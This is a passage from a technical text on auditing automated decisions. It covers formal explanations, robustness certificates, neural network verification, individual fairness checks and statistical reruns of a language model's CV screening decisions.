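Suppose postcode is a protected feature. None of A's three reasons contains postcode, so A's refusal did not depend on it. B's only reason does contain postcode, so B's refusal did depend on it.

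The proof has two directions. If some reason leaves out postcode, it still applies after the postcode changes, so the output stays the same. Conversely, if changing the postcode leaves the output the same, the other four features are sufficient by themselves, and the deletion algorithm will reduce them to a reason without postcode.

For one yes-or-no feature, an auditor can get the same answer by rerunning the file with the other value. The test is more useful when there are several protected features. It then checks whether every sufficient reason contains at least one of them, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains. A solver can check this in one query if the auditor fixes all the unprotected features and asks whether the output can change. With 20 protected yes-or-no features, trying every combination by rerunning the file would take more than a million runs.

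Reasons can also expose bias in decisions that the auditor hasn't looked at. Take an applicant with 0 for all five features. This refusal has three sufficient reasons:

- {I = 0, E = 0}
- {I = 0, S = 0}
- {E = 0, S = 0, Z = 0}

Postcode did not decide the refusal, because two of the reasons leave it out. But the third reason includes postcode and is minimal, so the rule must approve some applicant who matches everything in that reason except postcode. That applicant has a favoured postcode and would be refused without it. The auditor can therefore use this file to show that postcode decides someone else's application, even though it did not decide this one. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* gives the general result that if some but not all of the reasons for a decision contain a protected feature, the decision is unbiased but the model is biased.

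### Combinations that never occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of features, including combinations that no real applicant has, so it can be longer than it needs to be. Suppose nobody without sufficient income has savings. A's insufficient income would then guarantee a refusal by itself, because long employment and a favoured postcode add up to at most 3.

The usual solution is to add such facts to the solver as constraints, so that a reason only has to hold for inputs that satisfy them. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the constraints. For example, an applicant who works part-time but has long employment and an inheritance scores 4, so the rule approves the loan despite the insufficient income.

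Constraints also cause problems for the test of protected features, as Sonna and Grastien (2025) show in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*. Suppose a model ignores gender, and changing only the gender in a real applicant's file would make the file impossible. Reversing the model's output for that impossible file alone would not change the decision for any real person. But the test would then classify the decision about this applicant as biased, because it relies on the output for the impossible file.

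### Yahya's credit rating

Sonna and Grastien propose a different definition meant to catch proxy discrimination, where an apparently neutral feature stands in for a protected one. Their example uses a small neural network and a simplified version of the German credit data with ten yes-or-no features. Gender is the protected feature. No woman in the data is both single and borrowing to buy a car, and they adopt this as a constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who is single and borrowing to buy a car must be a man.

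The model rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. One sufficient reason for the rating consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his buying a car and his being single. It doesn't include gender, but under the constraint it fits only men. Sonna and Grastien conclude that Yahya got his rating primarily because of his gender.

This doesn't follow. By the basic definition, a sufficient reason guarantees the same rating to anyone who matches Yahya on those five features, including a woman if one applied, so changing only his gender would not have changed the output. The paper's appendix includes a woman, Hawa, who matches all five, and the model rates her as a good risk too. She also breaks the constraint, so either she could not exist or the constraint is false.

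Knowing which people a reason fits does not establish what caused the decision. Suppose that all the lender's applicants with no savings and a recent default happen to be men. A's reason {S = 0, D = 1} then fits only men, although the lending rule has no input for gender. The lender may have chosen savings and defaults because they predict repayment or because they disadvantage men, and the reason would be the same in both cases. The fact that the reason fits only men is a useful lead, but the auditor would need other evidence, such as whether savings predict repayment equally well for men and women, or records of why the lender included them.

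The example doesn't meet the paper's definition of bias either, which requires a person for whom every sufficient reason contains the protected feature or fits only one gender. Sonna and Grastien give only one reason for Yahya, and A's refusal shows why one isn't enough. Even if {S = 0, D = 1} fits only men, A's other two reasons may fit women too. To prove their claim, Sonna and Grastien would have to rule out any reason for Yahya's rating that a real woman could match, such as one that left out marital status.

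They also have a separate test for fairness, which asks whether a woman of equal "aptitude" would get the same result. The test relies on a mapping that pairs reasons for men with reasons for women. They pair Yahya's reason with one for women who match him on age, savings and loan length but are not single. The model rates these women as good risks too, so the decision counts as biased but fair. The solver can check the ratings, but someone has to justify the pairing.

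### Too many reasons

A decision can have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender looks for 20 warning signs and refuses anyone who has at least 10. An applicant with all 20 has 184,756 sufficient reasons, one for each choice of 10 signs, and the lender could report whichever it liked best.

Darwiche and Hirth's answer is the "complete reason", which joins all the sufficient reasons with "or" and is often much shorter than a list of them. A's complete reason is that at least two of the following are true: insufficient income, no savings and a recent default. For the applicant with the warning signs, it is that at least 10 of the 20 signs are present. Darwiche and Hirth also use the complete reason to decide when an auditor may say "because", which they allow only if there is a single sufficient reason. An auditor can therefore say that the lender refused B because of B's employment,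 savings and postcode, but cannot make a "because" statement about A.

Another answer is to score each feature by the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) describes this score, called formal feature attribution. For A, income, savings and default each score 2/3, while employment and postcode score 0. SHAP, by contrast, gave A's postcode a small score. For B, employment, savings and postcode each score 1. But a score above zero doesn't prove that a feature decided the outcome. For the applicant with 0 for every feature, postcode scores 1/3, yet a favoured postcode would not have helped.

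### Reasons that are too long or too broad

A minimal reason isn't always the smallest one. The applicant with 0 for everything has two minimal reasons with two features and one with three, and the deletion algorithm could return any of them. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) look for the smallest reason in linear models that can refer uncertain cases to a person. Referrals tend to need larger reasons because a reason has to keep the score between two limits. If the lender referred everyone who scored exactly 3, the only sufficient reason for B's referral would be all five features, since changing any of them would change the score.

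Sampling does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the model. In tests on ten public datasets, Fernandes and Rocha found that Anchors, a popular sampling method, gave shorter explanations that were not always faithful.

Contrastive sets may serve applicants better than sufficient reasons because they are usually much shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets, which had 27 features on average. For models made of many small decision trees, the median sufficient reason had 8 features and the median contrastive set had 1. For small neural networks, the medians were 15 and 1. A lender could give the applicant the contrastive sets and give the auditor the sufficient reason.

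Short reasons have a drawback too, because they can cover people about whom the model is much less certain. A missed the pass mark by five points, but {S = 0, D = 1} also covers people who miss it by one. Chagas and colleagues let the user set a minimum confidence for everyone a reason covers. If the lender wanted a margin of at least two points, {I = 0, D = 1} would still work, but A's other two reasons would have to include postcode. In their experiments on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, the stronger guarantee made explanations only slightly longer.

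### Counterfactuals that hold for more than one file

A contrastive set guarantees only that some change to its features would work. Ignatiev and colleagues add a sufficient reason to produce the broader counterfactuals that they recommend:

1. Find a contrastive set, and an altered file in which changing those features gives a different output.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the new output that includes all the changed features.
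3. Tell the applicant to make the changes and to keep the other values in that reason as they are.

For A, one contrastive set is {I, S}. With sufficient income and savings, A would score 4 and get the loan. The sufficient reason for this approval is {I = 1, E = 1, S = 1}, so the advice is to get sufficient income and savings while keeping long employment. A would then be approved regardless of the values for postcode and default. An ordinary counterfactual would omit the condition about employment.

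The freedom this leaves depends on the model. For the tree-based models in the tests, an average of 58% of the features could take any value without affecting the guaranteed result. For neural networks, the average was 17%, and in 22% of cases the guarantee covered only the single altered file. When the program looked for altered files further from the threshold, the average for neural networks rose to 22%, and the share of cases where the guarantee covered only one file fell to 12%.

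Listing all the nearest counterfactuals instead was often impractical. Even for the tree-based models, the program did not finish within five minutes for 428 of the 3,755 decisions. One decision for which it did finish had 17,697 nearest counterfactuals.

### Which models a solver can handle

The deletion algorithm needs only one query per feature, but each query can be difficult. For a linear rule, each query is a sum, and even the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. The auditor calculates how many points each feature could add to A's score if it were free: 0 for employment, 1 for postcode, 2 for savings, and 3 each for income and default. A missed the pass mark by 5 points, so the refusal is guaranteed as long as the total stays below 5. The auditor first frees the features that could add the fewest points. Employment, postcode and savings add up to 3. Freeing either income or default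 as well would bring the total to 6, so both stay fixed. Sorting the features takes most of the time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

| Model | Finding any sufficient reason | Finding the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | Hard |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The results for decision trees come from Darwiche and Ji, who also show that a tree's shortest contrastive sets are easy to list. Hardness can also depend on the approach. Shih and colleagues proved that converting a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model, into a decision diagram is hard, but Marques-Silva and others later found a fast way to explain such classifiers without converting them.

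Hard problems can also be manageable at moderate sizes. Ignatiev and colleagues used a laptop to find a sufficient reason for all 3,755 decisions, with both kinds of model. The median time was 0.27 seconds for boosted trees, with 50 trees per possible outcome, and less than 0.1 seconds for neural networks, though the largest network had only 1,121 parameters.

### Larger neural networks

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) can handle larger networks because it weakens the guarantee. Its reasons for an image classifier's output are sets of pixels. If those pixels stay fixed and each of the others changes only slightly, for example by up to 5% of the brightness range, the output stays the same. For a loan, a comparable guarantee would be that the refusal stands if A's other figures shift by a few dollars. A would not learn from it whether a large amount of savings would have helped.

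FAME also frees many pixels at once, so checking each pixel separately isn't enough. In A's file, freeing either income or the default alone can't change the refusal, but freeing both can. Separate checks would miss this. FAME instead calculates the most that each pixel could contribute to a change in the output and adds up these amounts, much as the auditor did with points. For a neural network, the amounts are cautious overestimates, so the program may keep some pixels that it could safely free. A slower exact tool can then free them.

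FAME followed by an exact check gave shorter reasons than the leading earlier tool, VERIX+, on three of four small networks. For one that reads handwritten digits, the average reason fell from 160 of 784 pixels to 114, and the time fell from 57 seconds to 34. On the fourth network, which classifies traffic signs, the reasons were slightly longer, at 333 features instead of 313, but the time fell from 56 seconds to 9.

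The researchers also tried a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on images of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed 476 pixels on average, which left more than half the image in the explanation. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which is odd because the final stage can only free more. The two averages may cover different sets of images. With either figure, the explanation is too long for a person to use, and nobody has shown that it is minimal.

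## Certificates and formal verification around a single input

FAME can explain larger networks because it lets the pixels outside a reason change only slightly. An auditor can also check, without identifying a reason, whether the decision would stay the same if every part of the input could change slightly. A local certificate provides a proof of this, or a bound with a stated error probability.

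### Two kinds of certificate

Inspection bodies use "certificate" differently, to mean their own statement that a product or process meets a standard. Gryz and Rojszczak meant this kind of certification when they proposed that the law presume a certified system's decisions to be correct.

In Germany, the association of TÜV inspection companies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI held a workshop in 2021 on whether inspectors could certify AI systems. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) summarised the results in a "certification readiness matrix", which scores from 0 to 10 how well an inspector could audit each of seven aspects of a system at each stage of its life. Traceability and risk management scored highest, because inspectors could adapt methods they already used. Security, safety, robustness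 and interpretability needed the most work. The scores were rough estimates based on the group's experience. One speaker said that experts had no generally agreed way to assess the robustness of neural networks.

Local certificates could help to address manipulated inputs, which performance tests can miss. Standards for face and fingerprint recognition, for example, limit how often a system may accept the wrong person. Berghoff and colleagues report that a system can meet such a limit in performance tests and still accept an image that an attacker has manipulated. An inspector could also require the manufacturer to prove, for a stated share of test images, that no change up to a certain size affects the result. The inspector would still have to examine the training data, the cameras and the way the company develops its software, because a proof about the network covers none of these.

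A mathematical certificate can show whether applicant B's refusal was stable, which a product certificate for the lender's system would not do. The rest of this section is about mathematical certificates.

### Local robustness

A model f is locally robust at a case x, within a radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

Researchers often measure distance by the largest change in any one feature, so the region around x is a box. With ordinary straight-line distance, the region is a ball. The maximal safe radius is the largest radius at which the decision is still stable, which is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different decision.

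The lending rule is a poor example here, because its features can only be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that a lender describes applicants by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and uses a very small neural network with two hidden units:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.9

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive output means approval. An applicant at (0.6, 0.2) gets 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the lender approves the loan. The auditor wants to know whether the approval would stand if each of the applicant's two numbers were off by up to 0.1.

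The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.
3. Both values are positive, so ReLU does not change them, and the output is at least 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so the method cannot certify the approval. But no applicant in the box gets −0.1, because the first hidden unit reaches its minimum only if x₂ is 0.3 and the second only if x₂ is 0.1. Since both units have positive inputs throughout the box, the output is exactly (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 0.9 = 2x₁ − 0.9. Its minimum is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.5, so the approval is stable.

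Interval bounds are sound, meaning that every certificate the method issues is true, but incomplete, meaning that it can fail to certify a stable decision. For this applicant, the interval method certifies the decision for any radius below 0.075, while the maximal safe radius is 0.15. An auditor who gets no certificate from an incomplete method should therefore record the result as "unknown", not "unstable".

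### Tighter bounds and complete methods

An auditor can get a tighter bound by carrying expressions through the network instead of numbers. In the example, x₂ then cancels out and the bound is exactly 0.1. This is harder for units whose input could be positive or negative, because the graph of ReLU bends at zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain in *When to Trust AI* that linear bound propagation replaces the bent graph with the area between two straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between −2 and 2, the upper line is 1 + z/2. At z = 0 this allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0.

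These errors build up from layer to layer. In an example network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a unit in the second layer computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its highest possible value is 6. Linear bounds give 7, and simple intervals give 8.

A complete method always reaches the right answer given enough time. One approach writes the network as exact constraints. Each uncertain unit gets an extra variable, which is 1 if the unit passes its input on and 0 if it outputs zero. An SMT solver or a similar program then searches the region for an input that changes the decision. Reluplex, an early solver for this problem, temporarily allows trial values that break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

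Branch and bound combines exact answers with bounds that are quick to compute. If the bound for a region is too loose, the program splits the region and bounds each piece separately. The table shows the result of splitting the range of x₂ in the lender's network, using only interval bounds.

| Range of x₂ | Minimum of first unit | Minimum of second unit | Bound on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
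| 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Two pieces aren't quite enough, because the output has to be above zero. With four pieces, every bound is positive, and the pieces together cover the whole box, so the approval is certified. If a piece had contained a refused applicant, the program would eventually have returned that applicant as a counterexample.

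The program has to choose its cuts well. Cutting the range of x₁ would never work here, because the piece that contains x₁ = 0.5 always keeps the bound of −0.1. Programs can also branch on hidden units, treating the positive and negative cases separately so that ReLU is a straight line in each. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the number of uncertain units.

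### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new model g from the original model f without analysing the network. To decide a case, g adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two possible answers and f approves a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then approves every input whose straight-line distance from x is less than

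R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16 when σ = 0.5.

The formula comes from a worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and at most 1% of the cloud lies where f refuses. Moving x also moves the cloud, which may then include more refusals. Their share grows fastest if all the refusals lie beyond a flat boundary on one side. That boundary is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from x, so x has to move that far before refusals make up half the cloud.

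Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the auditor estimates a lower bound from samples, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. By the 3/n rule, about 300 noisy copies with no refusal give 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99. With 3,000 such copies, the bound rises to 0.999, but the radius only grows to about 1.55.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model g, not to the original network f. In the lender's network, with σ = 0.5, about 69% of noisy copies of the applicant at (0.6, 0.2) get approval, which gives a radius of about 0.24. But the original network refuses an applicant at (0.44, 0.2), only 0.16 away. The certificate is still correct, because the smoothed model would approve that applicant, but it doesn't cover decisions made with the original network. A lender that uses the smoothed model has to run it many times for each decision and store the random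 seeds to replay the decision later.

### What verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests programs that verify networks directly. For each problem, the program is given a network and a property, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 2025 main track had eight teams and 16 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 main track had 13 programs and 24 sets, containing 3,373 problems. The table shows some of the results from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

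| Program | Place | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, settled about 94% of the problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branching, settled 46%, which means many of the problems are fairly easy. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

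The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier, with 18 problems. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400, which means it scored points on every set. It must therefore have settled at least one problem about VGG16, though it may have done so by finding a counterexample, which is often easier than finding a proof. The smaller networks included 45 for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 13,000 parameters each. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days, but the contest allowed less than two minutes.

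Size is only one of the difficulties. One set of problems used image classifiers that their developer had trained to be easy to certify. The table compares their ordinary accuracy with their certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that the classification would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to the stated fraction of its full range.

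| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Training for the larger region lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 26 percentage points. Even with this training, about 5% of the 60,000 checks on these and three similar networks timed out after 1,000 seconds.

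An auditor also has to trust the verifier. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The contest judges rejected such a claim only if somebody produced a valid counterexample. The designers therefore hid counterexamples in some problems. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require programs to produce proofs of these claims.

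Rounding causes another problem, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds at every step. A counterexample very close to the threshold may therefore work on one computer and fail on another. For a loan decision, the auditor could require a small safety margin, such as an output above 0.001 instead of above 0.

### Individual fairness

The same methods can check whether a system treats similar people alike. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave this requirement, called individual fairness, its best-known mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). It uses one distance between people, d, and another between outcomes, D. A system M is fair if

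D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′

The constant L limits how quickly outcomes may change as people become less alike. The distance between people should reflect only relevant differences. If postcode is irrelevant to lending, B and an otherwise identical applicant with the favoured postcode are at distance 0, so they must get the same outcome. The lending rule approves one and refuses the other, so it is unfair for any value of L.

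A system that gives only a yes or a no will usually break this condition somewhere, because two people just above and just below a threshold can be almost identical but get opposite outcomes. Dwork and colleagues therefore let M assign probabilities to the outcomes, so that the chance of approval can change gradually.

For one decision, an auditor can ask the simpler question of how far the relevant features could change before the decision changed, if the protected features could take any value. She can calculate this with local robustness tools. For each possible combination of protected features, she finds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision from the original, then keeps the smallest distance.

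Suppose postcode is the protected feature and distance is the number of other features changed. B's distance is 0, because changing the postcode alone reverses the refusal. Reversing A's refusal takes at least two other changes with either postcode, so it would stand even if the postcode and any one other feature were different.

FairProof (Yadav et al., 2024) can give each customer a certificate of this type for a neural network, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the company calculated the certificate correctly from the model it had committed to.

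In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) checks individual fairness across the whole input space for ensembles of decision trees. When a model fails, the software lists the counterexamples, which may show, for example, which combinations of sex and marital status the model favours. It can then use these known faults from the model audit to flag a later decision that falls under one of them.

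### Searching for a counterexample near one applicant

An auditor who can only query a system can't prove that a decision is fair, but she can look for evidence that it is unfair. *Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, describes a monitor that looks for such evidence while a system is in use. The monitor builds on research into "software doping", where a manufacturer adds hidden functions against the interests of users or society, as in the diesel emissions scandal. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) gives a fuller account of the method.

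Baum and colleagues use the example of an imaginary university that scores applicants to a PhD programme by the rank of their last university, their grades and a test result. An employee called Unica rejects applicants below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring. Baum and colleagues replace the constant L with a function f, which sets how much two applicants' scores may differ for a given distance between the applicants. They also require each comparison to be between a real applicant and a possible alternative, because unfairness between two imaginary people harms nobody.

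For a real applicant a and an invented applicant s, the fairness score is

f(d(a, s)) − D(M(a), M(s))

A negative value means that the two outcomes differ by more than the rule allows. The monitor searches for the lowest value as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the real applicant.
2. Make a random change to the invented applicant and compute the new fairness score.
3. Keep the change if it lowers the score. If it raises the score, sometimes keep it anyway, so that the search does not get stuck.
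4. Repeat until time runs out, and report the lowest score found and the invented applicant who produced it.

Dividing the fairness score by the allowed difference makes cases comparable. If two applicants are allowed to differ by up to 2 points but differ by 6, the fairness score is −4 and the normalised score is −2, which means the difference is three times the limit.

In the example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. One is Alexa, whom the university would reject. Her invented counterpart differs only in having attended the university ranked one place below hers, yet scores high enough to pass. Unica learns that most students at Alexa's university, but not at the other, are people of colour, so she may have found racial discrimination. Another is John, who has an average score despite poor grades and a test result of only 13%. His counterpart scores much lower, and Unica concludes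 that John's score was too high.

The search found the same kind of fault in both cases, but only Alexa was at a disadvantage. A counterexample shows that the system treated two similar people differently, but a person still has to work out whether the difference was justified and, if not, which result was wrong. The university and its applicants are fictional, so the example explains the method but gives no evidence of how often it would help in practice.

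Unlike a verifier, the monitor cannot prove fairness. Any unfairness it reports is a real violation of the chosen rule, but it can miss violations. Baum and colleagues warn against designing such a tool so that users mistake an unsuccessful search for proof of fairness. The monitor also misses unfairness that entered before the system ran, such as a wrong test result in Alexa's file.

### When a wrong decision has a valid certificate

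In the diabetes program that Judson and colleagues examined, faulty code produced a BMI of 0.05 for a person whose actual BMI was about 36. If the decision tree reports a high risk only at a BMI of 30 or more, its low-risk result is extremely stable, because the BMI it receives could rise almost 600-fold without changing the output. A certificate of the tree's stability would be valid even though the result would be wrong.

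Researchers who test verifiers can avoid this problem by using cases with known answers. The definition in Kwiatkowska and Zhang requires every input in the region to get the correct label, so a wrong decision automatically fails. Certified accuracy also requires the correct label. But when a lender decides on a new applicant, nobody knows yet whether the applicant would repay, so an auditor can prove only that the decision is stable.

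Gisolfi argues that developers should prefer models that are robust when they are right and fragile when they are wrong. A model that is robustly wrong makes errors that no small change in the input would reveal. If errors tended to be fragile, staff could review every decision that failed to get a certificate and catch many of the errors. Developers can measure this tendency on past cases with known outcomes. But a certificate for a new case would then be only statistical evidence that the decision is right, and its strength would depend on how well the past cases matched the new one.

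A certificate can still help explain an error. If a wrong refusal was certified to stay the same under input changes larger than any likely measurement error, the auditor can rule out slight inaccuracies in the inputs as the cause. She should look instead for a large error in the file, a fault in the surrounding code or a bad rule.

### Who chooses the region

A critic could object that the region is arbitrary and that its size largely determines the result. Gisolfi used more than 100,000 test cases, each with over 300 features, to check a tree ensemble that screens vehicles for dangerous radioactive material at US ports of entry. The allowed change in each feature was a multiple of its standard deviation.

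| Allowed change, in standard deviations | Decisions that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 22.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% |
| 1 | 0.15% |

The same model looks almost perfectly stable in the first row and almost completely unstable in the last. A company that can choose the region after seeing such results can obtain a certificate for nearly any decision. Some published tests use regions of little practical interest. For example, in one set of problems in the 2026 competition, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

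Reporting the maximal safe radius removes one arbitrary choice, because readers can compare the radius with whatever change they consider realistic. They still need a sensible way to measure distance, and Gisolfi concedes that there is no single correct way to scale features that vary so differently. Finding the exact radius takes a lot of computation, so an auditor often has to settle for a lower bound, such as the 0.075 from the interval method.

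The region is easier to defend if it is based on facts about the case. If a sensor is accurate to within 2%, the auditor can check whether any error of that size would change the decision. One set of problems in the competition does something similar for text. A sentence and generated variations with the same meaning are converted to lists of numbers, and the region is the smallest box that contains them all. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, but it has some connection to how people write.

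Many real errors aren't small. When a data-scraping program adds another person's offence to someone's file, as in the case O'Neil described, the false file may be far from the true one by any ordinary measure of distance. An auditor worried about such errors should include them in the region, for example by letting the offence be present or absent while everything else stays fixed.

### Whether stability is the right property

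Even a well-chosen region may have the wrong shape to include the dangerous changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard camera image in which changing one pixel to green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. A certificate that lets every pixel change by up to 1/255 doesn't cover this attack, which changes one pixel by much more than that. Berghoff and colleagues describe a similar threat, in which someone puts a sticker on the road so that a car fails to recognise a stop marking.

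Stability can also be a fault. A lender's model that approved everybody would get a certificate for every decision and every region, but such a model should respond to some changes in income. The radiation detector should likewise change its answer when a harmless load becomes dangerous.

Verification should check the property that people care about, which may not be stability under small changes. The physicists who built the radiation detector wanted to be sure that the type of vehicle could never change a "dangerous" rating to a "safe" one. Gisolfi tested six of their models by letting about ten vehicle features vary by up to three standard deviations while keeping the measurements of the radioactive source fixed.

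All six models were between 98.6% and 98.7% accurate. Three kept the same rating in every test case. The other three, including the most accurate, had counterexamples in 0.002% to 0.044% of cases. In one counterexample, a slightly smaller vehicle with a slightly smaller payload could have carried the same dangerous source past the detector. The fault occurred only when one feature was between 0 and 5.6, but the test let that feature change by 432 in either direction, so random sampling could easily have missed it.

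The proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of the test cases, so they don't establish Gisolfi's conclusion that the three successful models will never lower a risk rating because of the vehicle alone. But each check took less than a second on average, so a port could run one for every vehicle as it arrives.

Properties like this are becoming easier to state for neural networks too. According to Ladner and colleagues, a new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, can express properties that involve several runs of the same network. An auditor could use it to ask whether any two applicants who differ only in postcode get different decisions. Someone with authority over lending would still have to decide which feature should make no difference.

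## Decisions made by language models and agents

An auditor can test whether postcode affects a lending model's decisions by changing only the postcode. This is harder with a large language model, which takes open text as input. An employer might give the model a job advert and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. These documents have no field for religion, but the model may infer the candidate's religion from a name, a school or a line about voluntary work.

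A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it may recommend interviewing an applicant on one run and rejecting the same applicant on the next. It can also write out reasons for its recommendation, which are convenient for an auditor, but she has to find out whether they describe what produced the output.

### Rerunning a job application

Suppose a model rejects a candidate whose CV includes the line "volunteer treasurer at a mosque", and the employer's policy forbids any use of religion. The auditor suspects that the line counted against the candidate, so she changes "mosque" to "community centre" and leaves the rest of the CV as it was. Deleting the whole line would also remove evidence of financial experience, and a different result could then be due to the loss of either that evidence or the religious reference.

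She would learn little from one run of each version. Suppose the true chance of an interview is 42% with the mosque and 55% with the community centre. A single pair of runs then has a 32% chance of producing a rejection for the mosque and an interview for the community centre, a 19% chance of the opposite, and a 49% chance of no difference. Even if the wording had no effect and both chances were 50%, the two results would differ half the time.

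She runs each version 200 times, with the same model version, instructions and settings as in the original decision:

| Version of the CV | Interviews | Rejections | Share interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | 84 | 116 | 42% |
| Community centre | 110 | 90 | 55% |

The difference is 13 percentage points. With n runs of each version and interview shares p₁ and p₂, its standard error is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[(0.42 × 0.58 + 0.55 × 0.45)/200] ≈ 0.05

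The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 3 to 23 points. It excludes zero, so she has good evidence that the wording matters. If she had stopped at 20 runs of each version and seen 8 and 11 interviews, the interval would have run from −16 to +46 points, and she would have had almost no evidence of an effect. Small effects take many more runs to detect. She would need about 1,600 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

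She should also choose the suspected cue before she sees any results. If she tests 20 phrases that have no effect on the decision, with a 5% false-alarm rate, on average one will wrongly appear to have an effect.

The model rejects the candidate in 58 of every 100 runs when the line says "mosque" and in 45 when it says "community centre". If the word "mosque" never helps, 13 of the 58 rejections, or 22%, would have been interviews with the other wording. But if the word helps on some runs and hurts on more, as many as 55 of the 58 rejections could have depended on it. Rerunning the model can't narrow that range. The auditor can therefore report that the word cut the candidate's chance of an interview by about 13 percentage points, but not that the candidate would otherwise have got one.

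A stored random seed helps less than it did with the lending rule. It may let her replay the original run, but once she changes the text, the outcome for the same seed depends on how the software turns random numbers into words.

She can avoid sampling if the model answers with a single word and the provider discloses the probability of each word, because she can then read off the chance of an interview for each version. This doesn't work when the model writes its reasoning first, because the chance of each answer then depends on the reasoning it happens to write. Some employers set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely word. Results are then mostly repeatable, and one rerun may be enough to show that a change of wording flips the answer. But in a borderline case, moving the education section above the employment section might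 flip it too. To show that the mosque matters more than trivial changes, she would still have to compare the two versions across many harmless rewordings.

### Hints that change the answer

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. Many researchers treat it as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against this. It looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them presented the technique as a way to interpret a model. Among the medical papers, 16 out of 42 did.

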